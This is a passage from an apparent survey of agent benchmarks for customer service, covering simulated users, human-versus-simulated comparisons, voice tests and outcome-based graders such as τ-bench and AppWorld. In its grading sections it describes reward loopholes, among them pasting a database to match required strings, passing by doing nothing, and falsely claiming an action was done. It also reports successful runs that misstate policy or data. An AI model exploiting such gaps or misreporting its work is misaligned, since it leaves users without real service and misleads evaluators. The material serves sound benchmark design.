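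The first check already showed the SIM fault, but the agent had asked only about airplane mode and the signal, and the user answered only that, so the agent needed another exchange to learn of the fault. The second request was correct but brought no visible improvement. An agent that took this as a sign of a wrong diagnosis might have had the user turn airplane mode back on. The agent also had to go slightly beyond the manual, which has an instruction to reinsert a SIM card that shows as "missing" but none for an "invalid" one.

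Telecom's grader runs only the assertions, so the agent would still have passed if it had also told John to reset his network settings and restart the phone.

### What it costs to work through a user

In the original tests, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. On the telecom tasks, o4-mini solved 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same problems in three set-ups to find out how much of the difficulty came from the user.

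| Set-up | Who holds the phone's tools | What the agent gets besides the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The user | Only what the user says |
| No user | The agent | A ticket with the problem and the condition for success |
| Oracle plan | The user | The full list of calls that solve the problem, for both sides |

Without a user, John Smith's problem becomes a short series of tool calls. In the sample run, the agent checks the phone's status, turns off airplane mode, checks the SIM card and reseats it. These are the same four calls to the phone's tools, in the same order, as in the conversation.

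GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a simulated user than without one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Adding these differences back to the default scores gives success rates of about 52% and 67% without a user, so each model's rate fell by a little over a third.

Barres and colleagues conclude that coordination and communication are critical bottlenecks, more so than reasoning. Their results don't quite support the comparison with reasoning. GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks when it held every tool and had no user to guide, and adding a user raised its failure rate by another 18 percentage points. For o4-mini, the figures were about 33% and 25 points. Working through a user clearly made both models fail more often, but each model's failure rate without a user was larger than the increase from adding one.

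Results on the longest tasks support the same conclusion. With a user, both models' success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The gap between success with and without a user shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones, so success without a user must also have been low on the long tasks.

Giving the agent the solution helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The agent then no longer has to diagnose the problem but still has to get the user to carry out the steps. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed manual that sets out a workflow for each complaint. It raised scores slightly both with and without a user, but lowered them when the agent already had the solution. The researchers suspect that two sets of directions confused the models.

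### What the comparison controls for

The tests with and without a simulated user have the same model, faults, phone and final check. A model that doesn't know that picture messages need mobile data should do worse in both, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

Several other things change along with the user, however:

- **Information.** Without a user, the agent reads the phone's full output, including details it didn't ask about. It also knows from the ticket what counts as success. With a user, it has to draw both out of the conversation.
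- **Length.** Every phone action takes a request and a reply, so the agent has a longer history to keep track of.
- **Number of tools.** Without a user, the agent has all 43 tools instead of 13. This probably makes its task harder, in which case the 18 and 25 points understate the cost of the conversation.
- **The user's own mistakes.** Human reviewers found mistakes that could prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations, so a few of GPT-4.1's 18 points may belong to the simulated user.
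- **Wording of the manual.** The team rephrased instructions such as "ask the user to do X" as "perform action X".

The drops of 18 and 25 points therefore come from working through this particular simulated user. They reflect the difficulty of explaining a step clearly, along with lost information, longer runs and the user's errors, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The results for different types of user are harder to interpret. Each telecom task has a simulated user with an easy persona, a hard persona or none, assigned at random. The easy persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and gives detailed feedback. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and worries about losing photos when asked to restart the phone. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. But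 they did no better with users who had no persona than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. Since each task has only one persona, some of these differences may come from the faults to be fixed rather than the personas.

### Scores of 99% in 2026

Telecom was the hardest of τ²-bench's three domains for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and within a year models had almost solved it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports scores of 98.9% for GPT-5.4 and 98.7% for GPT-5.2. JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 lead the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%.

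According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each of these leaderboard scores comes from three attempts at each of the 114 tasks, or 342 runs. A score of 99.1% means three failed runs and 98.8% means four. First and third place therefore differ by one conversation, and the test can no longer rank strong models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its overall index with τ³-Bench Banking, which separates them better. Much of the banking test's difficulty comes from finding the right rule among about 700 documents, so it isn't simply a harder test of guiding a customer.

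The test conditions have changed since 2025. GPT-4.1 played the user in the original experiments, while Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3 235B. The user's instructions can change too. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with users, rewrites them after analyzing failures. The new instructions are to carry out requests "immediately and accurately", be helpful, and stop only when the goal is complete. Scores with that user aren't comparable with scores from the original prompt. But a high score doesn't require special prompts, since GPT-5.5 reached 98.0% "without prompt tuning", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

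The progress is too large for such changes to explain. Current models can diagnose several overlapping faults from a manual, choose the next question, interpret the reply and keep going after a repair has no visible effect. A score of 99% with a user means that removing the user could add no more than about one point, so the gap that Barres and colleagues measured has practically closed on these tasks.

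It has closed for one narrow kind of problem, though. All 2,285 tasks combine faults from the same 15 groups, and the manual covers the same few complaints. The code is public, so a developer could train a model on the 2,171 tasks outside the test set. Whether or not anyone has done so, a near-perfect score here doesn't carry over to other tool use. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on telecom but only 54.6% on Toolathlon, where the agent works alone in many different applications.

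### Guiding a real person

The simulated user is also much easier to guide than many real customers. Once it decides to reseat the SIM card, it calls `reseat_sim_card()` and the card is in place. A real person has to find the tray, may not have a pin to open it and can put the card in the wrong way round. The simulated librarian may write anxiously about an instruction because of her persona, but she never presses the wrong button when she follows it, and her phone tools are as reliable as the administrator's.

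The agent's manual also lists every action the user can take, under the same names as the user's tools. An agent could write "please run `reset_apn_settings`" and the simulated user would have a function with that name. A real customer would need to know which menu to open on that model of phone, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can explain this. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the gap between expert and novice, which requires the expert to work out what the customer understands and adapt the explanation.

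The rules for the simulated user remove other common difficulties. Real customers try things before they call and forget to mention them, change two settings when asked to change one, or say they have restarted the phone when they have only turned off the screen. An agent that never checks what the user reports can score well on telecom, because the simulated user is told to report what the phone shows.

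A near-perfect telecom score is good evidence that an agent can plan a repair and direct a cooperative user through it. Only a test with people could show how often the agent would get a real customer's phone working. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated users with real people, but only for the airline and retail tasks, where the customer has no tools.

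## How closely simulated users match real people

A simulated user can depart from its instructions and make a task impossible, and researchers have looked for this problem by reading transcripts. A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer, and researchers have looked for this by having people take its place.

### When the simulated user makes a mistake

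Barres and colleagues had reviewers read 200 τ²-bench conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. Two reviewers read each conversation and checked every user message against the simulator's general rules and the task's instructions. They also checked whether the user had used its tools correctly and whether the message followed naturally from the conversation. They called an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign otherwise.

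| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

(The caption of the published table says that telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself lists three.)

In retail and airline tasks, simulated customers most often erred by breaking rules about the form of the conversation, which usually did no harm. Critical errors mostly came from leaving out a condition or ending the conversation too early. In one retail conversation, the agent asked for final confirmation of a change to an order. The customer agreed but put the stop marker in the same message, so the run ended before the agent could make the change. In an airline conversation, the customer had instructions to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the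 agent said the flight was unavailable, the customer told it to search for other flights instead.

These rates are high compared with how often the agent failed. In the main tests, GPT-4.1 failed 26% of retail tasks and 44% of airline tasks. If it failed at similar rates in the reviewed conversations, critical user errors could account for nearly half of the retail failures and about 30% of the airline ones. In the original τ-bench, Yao and colleagues blamed the simulated customer for only 2% to 4% of the failed airline runs they examined. The two teams used different models and judged errors by different rules, so it's hard to say which figure is more accurate.

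Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the tools given to the simulated user. A retail customer has to work from a written description of what it owns, wants and would accept instead, and can forget or invent any of it. A telecom customer can check the phone and report what it shows. The reviewers found no invented facts or forgotten conditions in telecom. In all eight errors, the user ended the conversation to be transferred to a human before the agent had called the transfer tool.

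The tools may not be the only reason simulated telecom customers make fewer errors, because telecom requests are also simpler. Most telecom customers just want a working phone, while a retail customer may have a list of second choices. Barres and colleagues haven't tried giving the airline and retail customers tools. The difference in critical errors, three in 50 conversations for telecom and six in 50 for retail, could also easily be due to chance.

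### Putting people in the customer's place

In January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench's retail tasks. They had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times on every task, then picked three tasks at each success rate from none out of five to five out of five. This gave 18 tasks with an average success rate of 50%. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for the most expensive shorter bamboo one, and a garden hose for the type in a more recent order.

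The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with each group split into three age ranges. Each of the resulting nine groups had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE group, which had 22. Everyone did four tasks in a chat window with GPT-4o as the agent, and τ-bench's usual grader scored the results.

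With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 50.0% with simulated customers. This small difference hides larger ones in opposite directions. On the tasks that the agent had never solved with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks it had solved three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. To keep such gaps from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated an average that ignores their direction:

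gap = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>|

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants, the gap was 15.1 percentage points.

The way the tasks were chosen probably exaggerates this figure, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in another five runs with the same simulated customer. Chance is a less likely explanation for the middle tasks. The agent solves about 68% of all retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so more runs would probably have raised the middle tasks' success rates, away from the 39.0%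 with people.

The agent's success also depended on who the customer was.

| Participants | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| India | 46.2% | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | – | – |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and real results was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups, because all the AAVE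 speakers were Black and all the others were white. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Changing the model that plays the customer also changed the agent's score. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent averaged 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point spread is wider than the one in AppWorld-UL. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or its training data may have included the tasks.

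Simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar length and took a similar number of turns. But the simulated customers used polite words like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often.

Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 49% of the failures and the customer alone in 40%. With real people, they blamed the agent in 24% and the customer in 62%. They conclude that simulations can hide the misunderstandings that real users bring to a conversation.

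Some of the human errors probably come from the experiment, though, because the participants were acting out written instructions. If a participant forgets to mention the garden hose, the task fails, but a customer who really wants a different hose is less likely to forget it. Real customers also don't have a single correct outcome fixed in advance, and may be happy with a result that the grader would reject. People and simulated customers got different results from the same instructions in the study, but 45.2% isn't an estimate of how often real shoppers would get what they wanted.

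### Vague, mistaken and impatient users

The participants started with clear instructions. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often real requests are less clear, using 1,000 English dialogues sampled from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 sorted each dialogue into one of seven kinds of user behaviour, one ideal and six non-ideal, and labelled 22.6% as non-ideal. The most common problem was that users left out necessary information. The figure is only a rough guide to customer service, because a language model did the labelling and people may write differently to a shop's support agent than to a general chatbot.

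In June 2026, Yang and colleagues released RUT-Bench, a benchmark based on the same seven behaviours. It has 234 tasks in 59 simulated environments, such as healthcare, finance and travel. A language model wrote an ideal set of user messages for each task and then rewrote it in six ways, for a total of 1,638 test items. The table shows average success rates for the 19 models.

| User's behaviour | Five leading proprietary models | Seven large open models | Seven smaller or faster models |
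|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: clear and complete | 42.9% | 36.4% | 16.4% |
| Switches to unrelated goals | 39.3% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% | 31.6% | 12.6% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% | 28.6% | 12.0% |
| Makes contradictory demands | 33.7% | 29.1% | 11.6% |
| Refers to options that don't exist | 31.8% | 26.5% | 11.3% |
| Leaves out necessary information | 23.5% | 17.8% | 7.3% |

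Eighteen of the 19 models did worse with every kind of non-ideal user. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only about 1% of the tasks with ideal users, so its score could hardly fall. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 37.3%.

The low scores come mostly from the tasks and the grader, since even the leading models failed more than half of the tasks with ideal users. To pass, an agent must make every essential tool call in a permitted order and leave the right final state. For example, an agent that books the right room without first checking that it is free may fail. Calls in the wrong order were the most common cause of failure in the four models that Yang and colleagues analysed.

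Real users would also lower the scores less than a reader might expect from the table, because most requests in the WildChat sample were fine. GPT-5.4 solved 44.0% of tasks with ideal users and an average of 36.3% with the other six kinds. If 22.6% of its users were non-ideal, evenly divided among the six kinds, its success rate would fall only to about 42%, or to about 40% if all of those users left out necessary information.

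RUT-Bench's user messages are fixed in advance, as in BFCL's multi-turn conversations, so an agent that asks for a missing detail may never get an answer. Yang and colleagues checked that the agent can work out every missing value from the context, but they found that models often stopped and waited for the user to clarify. A real customer would often have answered, so the large drop in performance on incomplete requests probably overstates the problem.

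### Talking instead of typing

Real customers often call instead of typing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. In the realistic version, callers have various accents, and the line has background noise and short dropouts. Callers also interrupt, cough, murmur "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, and speak to someone else in the room.

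The caller and the agent can talk at the same time. The test program runs the call in steps of a fifth of a second, passing that much sound in each direction at each step. It can pause the call's clock between steps, so GPT-4.1 has time to decide whether to interrupt without leaving an unnatural silence. In one sample call about a jigsaw puzzle, the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent stopped talking and replied, "Sure, take your time."

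| Voice model | Clear audio, no interruptions | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok voice agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | 31% | 26% |

On the same tasks in text, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, solved 54%, and GPT-5 with reasoning solved 85%. With clear audio, the best voice model came close to GPT-4.1, so noise and accents explain only part of the gap between voice models and GPT-5. A voice agent also has to answer within about a second, while GPT-5 can take longer.

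Ray and colleagues tested the effects of accents, noise and interruptions separately on the retail tasks. Accents lowered the xAI model's success rate from 48% to 30% but hardly affected Google's. Background noise lowered each model's rate by only 2 to 4 points. A speech program generated the accents, so real speakers might get different results. Still, together with the results for AAVE speakers, these findings suggest that some customers can get much worse service than an average score indicates.

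Ray and colleagues also reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that text models could solve, and blamed the simulated caller for 14 of them. The agents' biggest problem was identifying the customer. They misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't look up the account. Here the simulated caller was probably easier to deal with than a real one. Ray and colleagues describe it as more patient than real users, with a perfect memory. It also reads a transcript of what the agent says, so it never mishears.

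Voice agents have improved quickly since then. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), the best result on τ-Voice rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, which is 79% of GPT-5's score in text. Sierra's *τ-voice* attributes the gains to voice models that reason explicitly. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports a lower top score of 52.1%, for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, from a separate run by Artificial Analysis. The simulated callers remain a concern, and *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) lists realistic simulated conversations as one of the two core challenges in testing voice agents.

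### Why developers keep using simulated users

Real people are far more expensive than simulated users. In the original τ²-bench tests, the simulated user cost about 6 cents per task, and one run of all three domains cost about $40 including the agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that speed, people would need more than 40 hours to test one agent on the 279 tasks in τ²-bench, and the same again for every repeat.

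Simulated users also allow comparisons that would be almost impossible with people, who would remember the task, get bored, or vary in unintended ways. Ray and colleagues can schedule the same noises and dropouts for every agent, or change only a caller's accent. Yang and colleagues can have a patient user and a hostile one give an agent the same task.

A simulator's mistakes may also affect some agents more than others, and so change their ranking. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think so. It tested simulated users on 500 long travel-booking tasks. Each simulated user got about 900 words of instructions, with fallback options and conditions such as booking a taxi for an hour after the train arrives. The test program decided in advance which bookings would fail, and the user had to make every request in the prescribed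 order. In one run, the user was told to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but skipped straight to Friday when Monday failed.

Teja and colleagues varied only how the assistant worded its replies. When Qwen3 235B simulated the user, the share of tasks in which it followed its instructions exactly changed by up to 30 percentage points.

| What the assistant's reply contains | Ordinary prompt | With ReUST |
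|---|---|---|
| Which task succeeded or failed | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Success or failure only | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Every value tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Details of the last attempt, plus suggestions after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Details of the last attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

When the assistant repeated what it had just tried, the simulated user could read its own progress in the conversation instead of having to remember it. An agent that happens to write such replies in an ordinary benchmark could therefore get a more reliable user, and a higher score, without being better at using tools. Teja and colleagues tested only open models, and the effect may be smaller with stronger models or shorter instructions.

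### Making simulated users more reliable

In ReUST, the remedy that Teja and colleagues propose, the simulated user writes notes before each message on the current task, the options it has tried, their results and what to do next. It gets these notes back on the next turn. With ReUST, the user's success rate hardly depended on the assistant's wording any more, and it rose from 84.6% to 97.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, the largest model tested.

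The simulated user's notes need to record whether its last attempt succeeded, as well as which options it has tried and which remain. When the notes left out the result of the last attempt, Qwen3 235B's success rate was only 35.0%, and in about half of the runs it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other car models on its list. Repeating the full instructions at every turn also made it do worse than it did with the ordinary prompt. For Qwen3 32B, the smallest model, even the complete ReUST method lowered success from 25.2% to 16.8%, so it doesn't help a model this small play a complicated customer.

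ReUST, the user tools in τ²-bench and ToolSandbox's list of what the user doesn't know all make simulated users follow their instructions more closely, but don't necessarily make them more like real people. Teja and colleagues point out that real users change earlier decisions, which their test would count as an error.

Attempts to make simulated users more human have had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated users to use fewer polite phrases, the gap between simulated and human results shrank by 4 to 6 points for AAVE speakers and for participants from India and Kenya, but grew by about 2 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Some of these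 changes may be noise, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level after the politeness instruction alone. Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing each agent with several models as the customer and, where possible, checking the results against people from different groups.

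## Grading by the final state

A simulated customer words its messages differently in every run, so τ-bench can't compare a conversation with a script. It uses outcome-based grading instead.

### The reward in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues multiply two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

Here *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one, and *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts. A run gets credit only if it passes both checks.

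In one retail task, Mei Davis has received an order with a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two for their cheapest versions. The shop's rules don't allow both, because a return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the agent can exchange items only from a delivered order. Mei's hidden instruction is that if she can't do both, she prefers whichever option saves her more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

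The bottle cost $54.04. To work out the other amount, the agent has to find the cheapest pet bed and the cheapest office chair in the catalogue, which together would save her $41.64. The return is better by $12.40, so a correct run makes exactly one write. The agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card that should receive the refund.

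The agent's messages must also contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can make any number of lookups in any order, since they don't change the database. The table applies the rule to five possible runs.

| What the agent does | Database | Messages | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, gets a yes, returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
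| Returns the bottle but rounds the other amount to "about $42" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for a yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because of runs like the last one, Yao and colleagues write that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. They accept this limitation because the rule is fast to compute and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

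### Whole databases, selected fields and tests

Comparing the whole database with the correct version catches unwanted changes anywhere in it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this method for 507 business tasks, such as retail returns and insurance claims. A duplicate support ticket or an unintended change to someone's insurance cover makes a run fail. The test program also lists the fields that differ, so a developer can see what went wrong. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's final reply must also meet a requirement written in plain language.

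Other graders check only the fields relevant to the task. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests agents on simulated phone apps, including WeChat for messaging and Ele.me for food delivery. A run passes if the target fields show the expected change, such as a new message in the chat history or a new order status. These checks allow harmless differences elsewhere in the data, but they also miss harmful ones. τ²-bench's telecom grader has the same weakness.

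AppWorld combines the two approaches. Each group of similar tasks has its own test program, which checks for the requested changes and for unwanted ones.

### AppWorld

AppWorld is the 2024 benchmark that Chen and colleagues later extended with a simulated user. *ProST* (2025), a study of how to train small models as agents, lists AppWorld's nine simulated apps: Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. The apps have 457 functions and 101 database tables, with 370,000 rows of data about some 100 invented people. A typical task involves about two apps and ten function calls.

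The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios. A scenario is a template such as "Buy me a {colour} shirt in size {size}", which becomes several tasks when the author fills in different values. Chen and colleagues explain that each scenario has a program with three parts. The setup prepares the starting data, the evaluation compares the data before and after the run, and the solution solves the task in code. The solution must pass the evaluation, which shows that the task is possible.

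The evaluation consists of unit tests, small checks like those programmers run on their own code. They typically check which tables have changed, whether the agent has edited or deleted existing records, and whether each new record matches an expected one. The agent passes only if every test passes. Because the tests describe what must be true at the end, they can accept several correct results instead of a single stored database.

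AppWorld reports two scores. *Task goal completion* is the share of tasks in which all tests pass, and *scenario goal completion* is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes every version of the task. On the original versions of Chen and colleagues' tasks, from July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% for task goal completion (87 of 102 tasks) and 70.6% for scenario goal completion (24 of 34 scenarios). Its 15 failures were spread over ten scenarios. The tasks come from AppWorld's "challenge" set, which includes apps that don't appear in the training tasks.

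Scores for larger parts of the benchmark are older. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists public leaderboard results for 521 tasks, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 18%, GPT-4.1 62% and Qwen3-14B 73%. It names only the model behind each agent. Qwen3-14B is a small open model, so its lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training on AppWorld or from a better agent program. Two versions of GPT-4o, released three months apart, scored 27% and 47%, which also suggests the agents differed in more than the model.

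### Three runs and four graders

Suppose Petra Lind asks the shop's agent to cancel her kettle order and gives the order number, 4417, and her email address. Three invented runs show where the graders' results differ.

- **Unusual route.** The agent finds the order through `find_orders` and Petra's email address, gets her approval and cancels it.
- **Extra change.** The agent looks up order 4417 by its number and cancels it with Petra's approval. It then also cancels order 4420, a lamp that she still wants.
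- **Empty claim.** The agent looks up order 4417 and tells Petra that it has cancelled the order and refunded $50, but it never calls `cancel_order`.

The call matcher requires exactly the calls `get_order("4417")` and `cancel_order("4417")`. The field check covers the status of order 4417 and its refund. The AppWorld-style tests check both and also require that no other order has changed.

| Run | Correct verdict | Call matching | Whole database | Selected fields | AppWorld-style tests |
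|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual route | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Extra change | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Empty claim | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two verdicts in bold are wrong. The call matcher rejects the email route, and the field check accepts the cancelled lamp order because it does not cover order 4420. A looser call matcher that checked only that the expected calls were present would also accept the lamp mistake. All four graders reject the empty claim, but a grader that read only the agent's last message could accept it.

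The other two graders would also misgrade slightly different runs. Suppose `cancel_order` stores a reason, and the agent writes "no longer needed" where the annotated database has "changed my mind". A comparison of the whole database would then reject a correct run unless it ignored that field. Or suppose the agent refunds Petra's $50 twice. The whole-database comparison would detect the second refund, but the AppWorld-style tests would accept the run if they checked for a $50 refund without counting the refunds.

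*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found some gaps of this kind in AppWorld's own tests. Abrich introduced mistakes into correct runs from 48 tasks. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, including every run that claimed success but wrote nothing. They were less reliable when a run did everything right and then repeated its last write. The repetition changed stored data in 15 tasks, and the tests accepted it in six. Adding a check on the number of new records caught all six duplicates without rejecting the correct runs.

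Abrich chose these edits after reading the tests, so six out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often AppWorld passes a faulty agent. But agents also repeat writes without anyone planting the mistake. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 runs created a payment request, and 29 of those made the same call twice. All 29 failed, nine of them at least partly because a test did count the requests.

Abrich suggests that one comparison of the whole final state could replace these separate checks. It would have its own drawbacks, because some fields, such as timestamps, differ between correct runs, and some tasks have several correct end states.

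### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

The annotated result can be wrong or incomplete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a grader accept every state a successful run could produce and also check data the task shouldn't affect.

τ-bench's instructions are meant to allow only one right result, but not all of them do. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, read 131 airline runs that had passed and found a few tasks whose annotation leaves out a legitimate alternative. In some cases, two parts of the grader contradicted each other. A check written in plain language accepted the alternative, but the database comparison rejected it because the agent had changed something. Other runs passed by accident, because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out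 an approved action.

Checking messages for fixed strings can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. In the water-bottle task, an agent would pass that part of the check if it wrongly promised Mei $154.04, which contains "54.04", or told her she would *not* save $54.04. Zhu and colleagues also warn about agents that list many possible answers. In 3.6% of retail tasks and 2% of airline tasks, about five tasks in all, the required text comes word for word from the database, so an agent could pass by pasting the whole database into the chat. A larger weakness is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because those tasks should leave the database unchanged.

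A faulty annotation can also make a correct agent fail. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The other two cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The grader required the string "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. The agent failed even though it had made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state.

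Barres and colleagues made such faults easier to find by splitting τ²-bench's checks into separate categories. When only the message check fails, a reviewer can see that and look for the mistake in the message or the annotation.

### Violations that leave no trace

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each τ-bench task to find out how many successful runs break the rules. They then had GPT-5 read every conversation along with the policy and check whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The table compares the ordinary success rate with the share of runs that also passed all six checks.

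| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, τ-bench's grader | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, with no violations | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, τ-bench's grader | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, with no violations | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on the ordinary measure but lower once violations counted. Human reviewers read 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the violations it reported. They read no other runs, so the review doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

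Many of these violations were false statements rather than forbidden actions. In the airline runs, 55% of Mistral's errors were misreported data or misstated rules, including wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. Cao and colleagues count every violation equally, so an agent that misstates a minor rule is penalized as much as one that makes a booking the policy forbids.

The share of successful runs that break a rule depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect τ²-bench reward, and found a violation in 48 of them. One very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which τ²-bench forbids but which would matter little to a customer.

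*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) looked for narrower violations in 1,368 retail runs. In 17 of them (about 1%), the agent looked up products before confirming who the customer was, and 13 of the 17 still got full reward. The retail checks don't cover whether the agent identifies the customer before taking other steps, or whether the customer's confirmation was valid. Some tools do refuse forbidden requests, which prevents certain violations without the grader.

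### Proxy-state evaluation

All of these methods assume the test has a working database, which can take a long time to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, February 2026). That paper, from a team at the payment company PayPal, proposes *proxy-state evaluation*, in which a language model works out what the database would contain if there were one.

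The test author writes a scenario with the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the starting data, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. Language models then play the user and the tools. After each tool call, another model, the *state tracker*, reads the run so far and writes down the current state:

*ŝ*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t</sub>)

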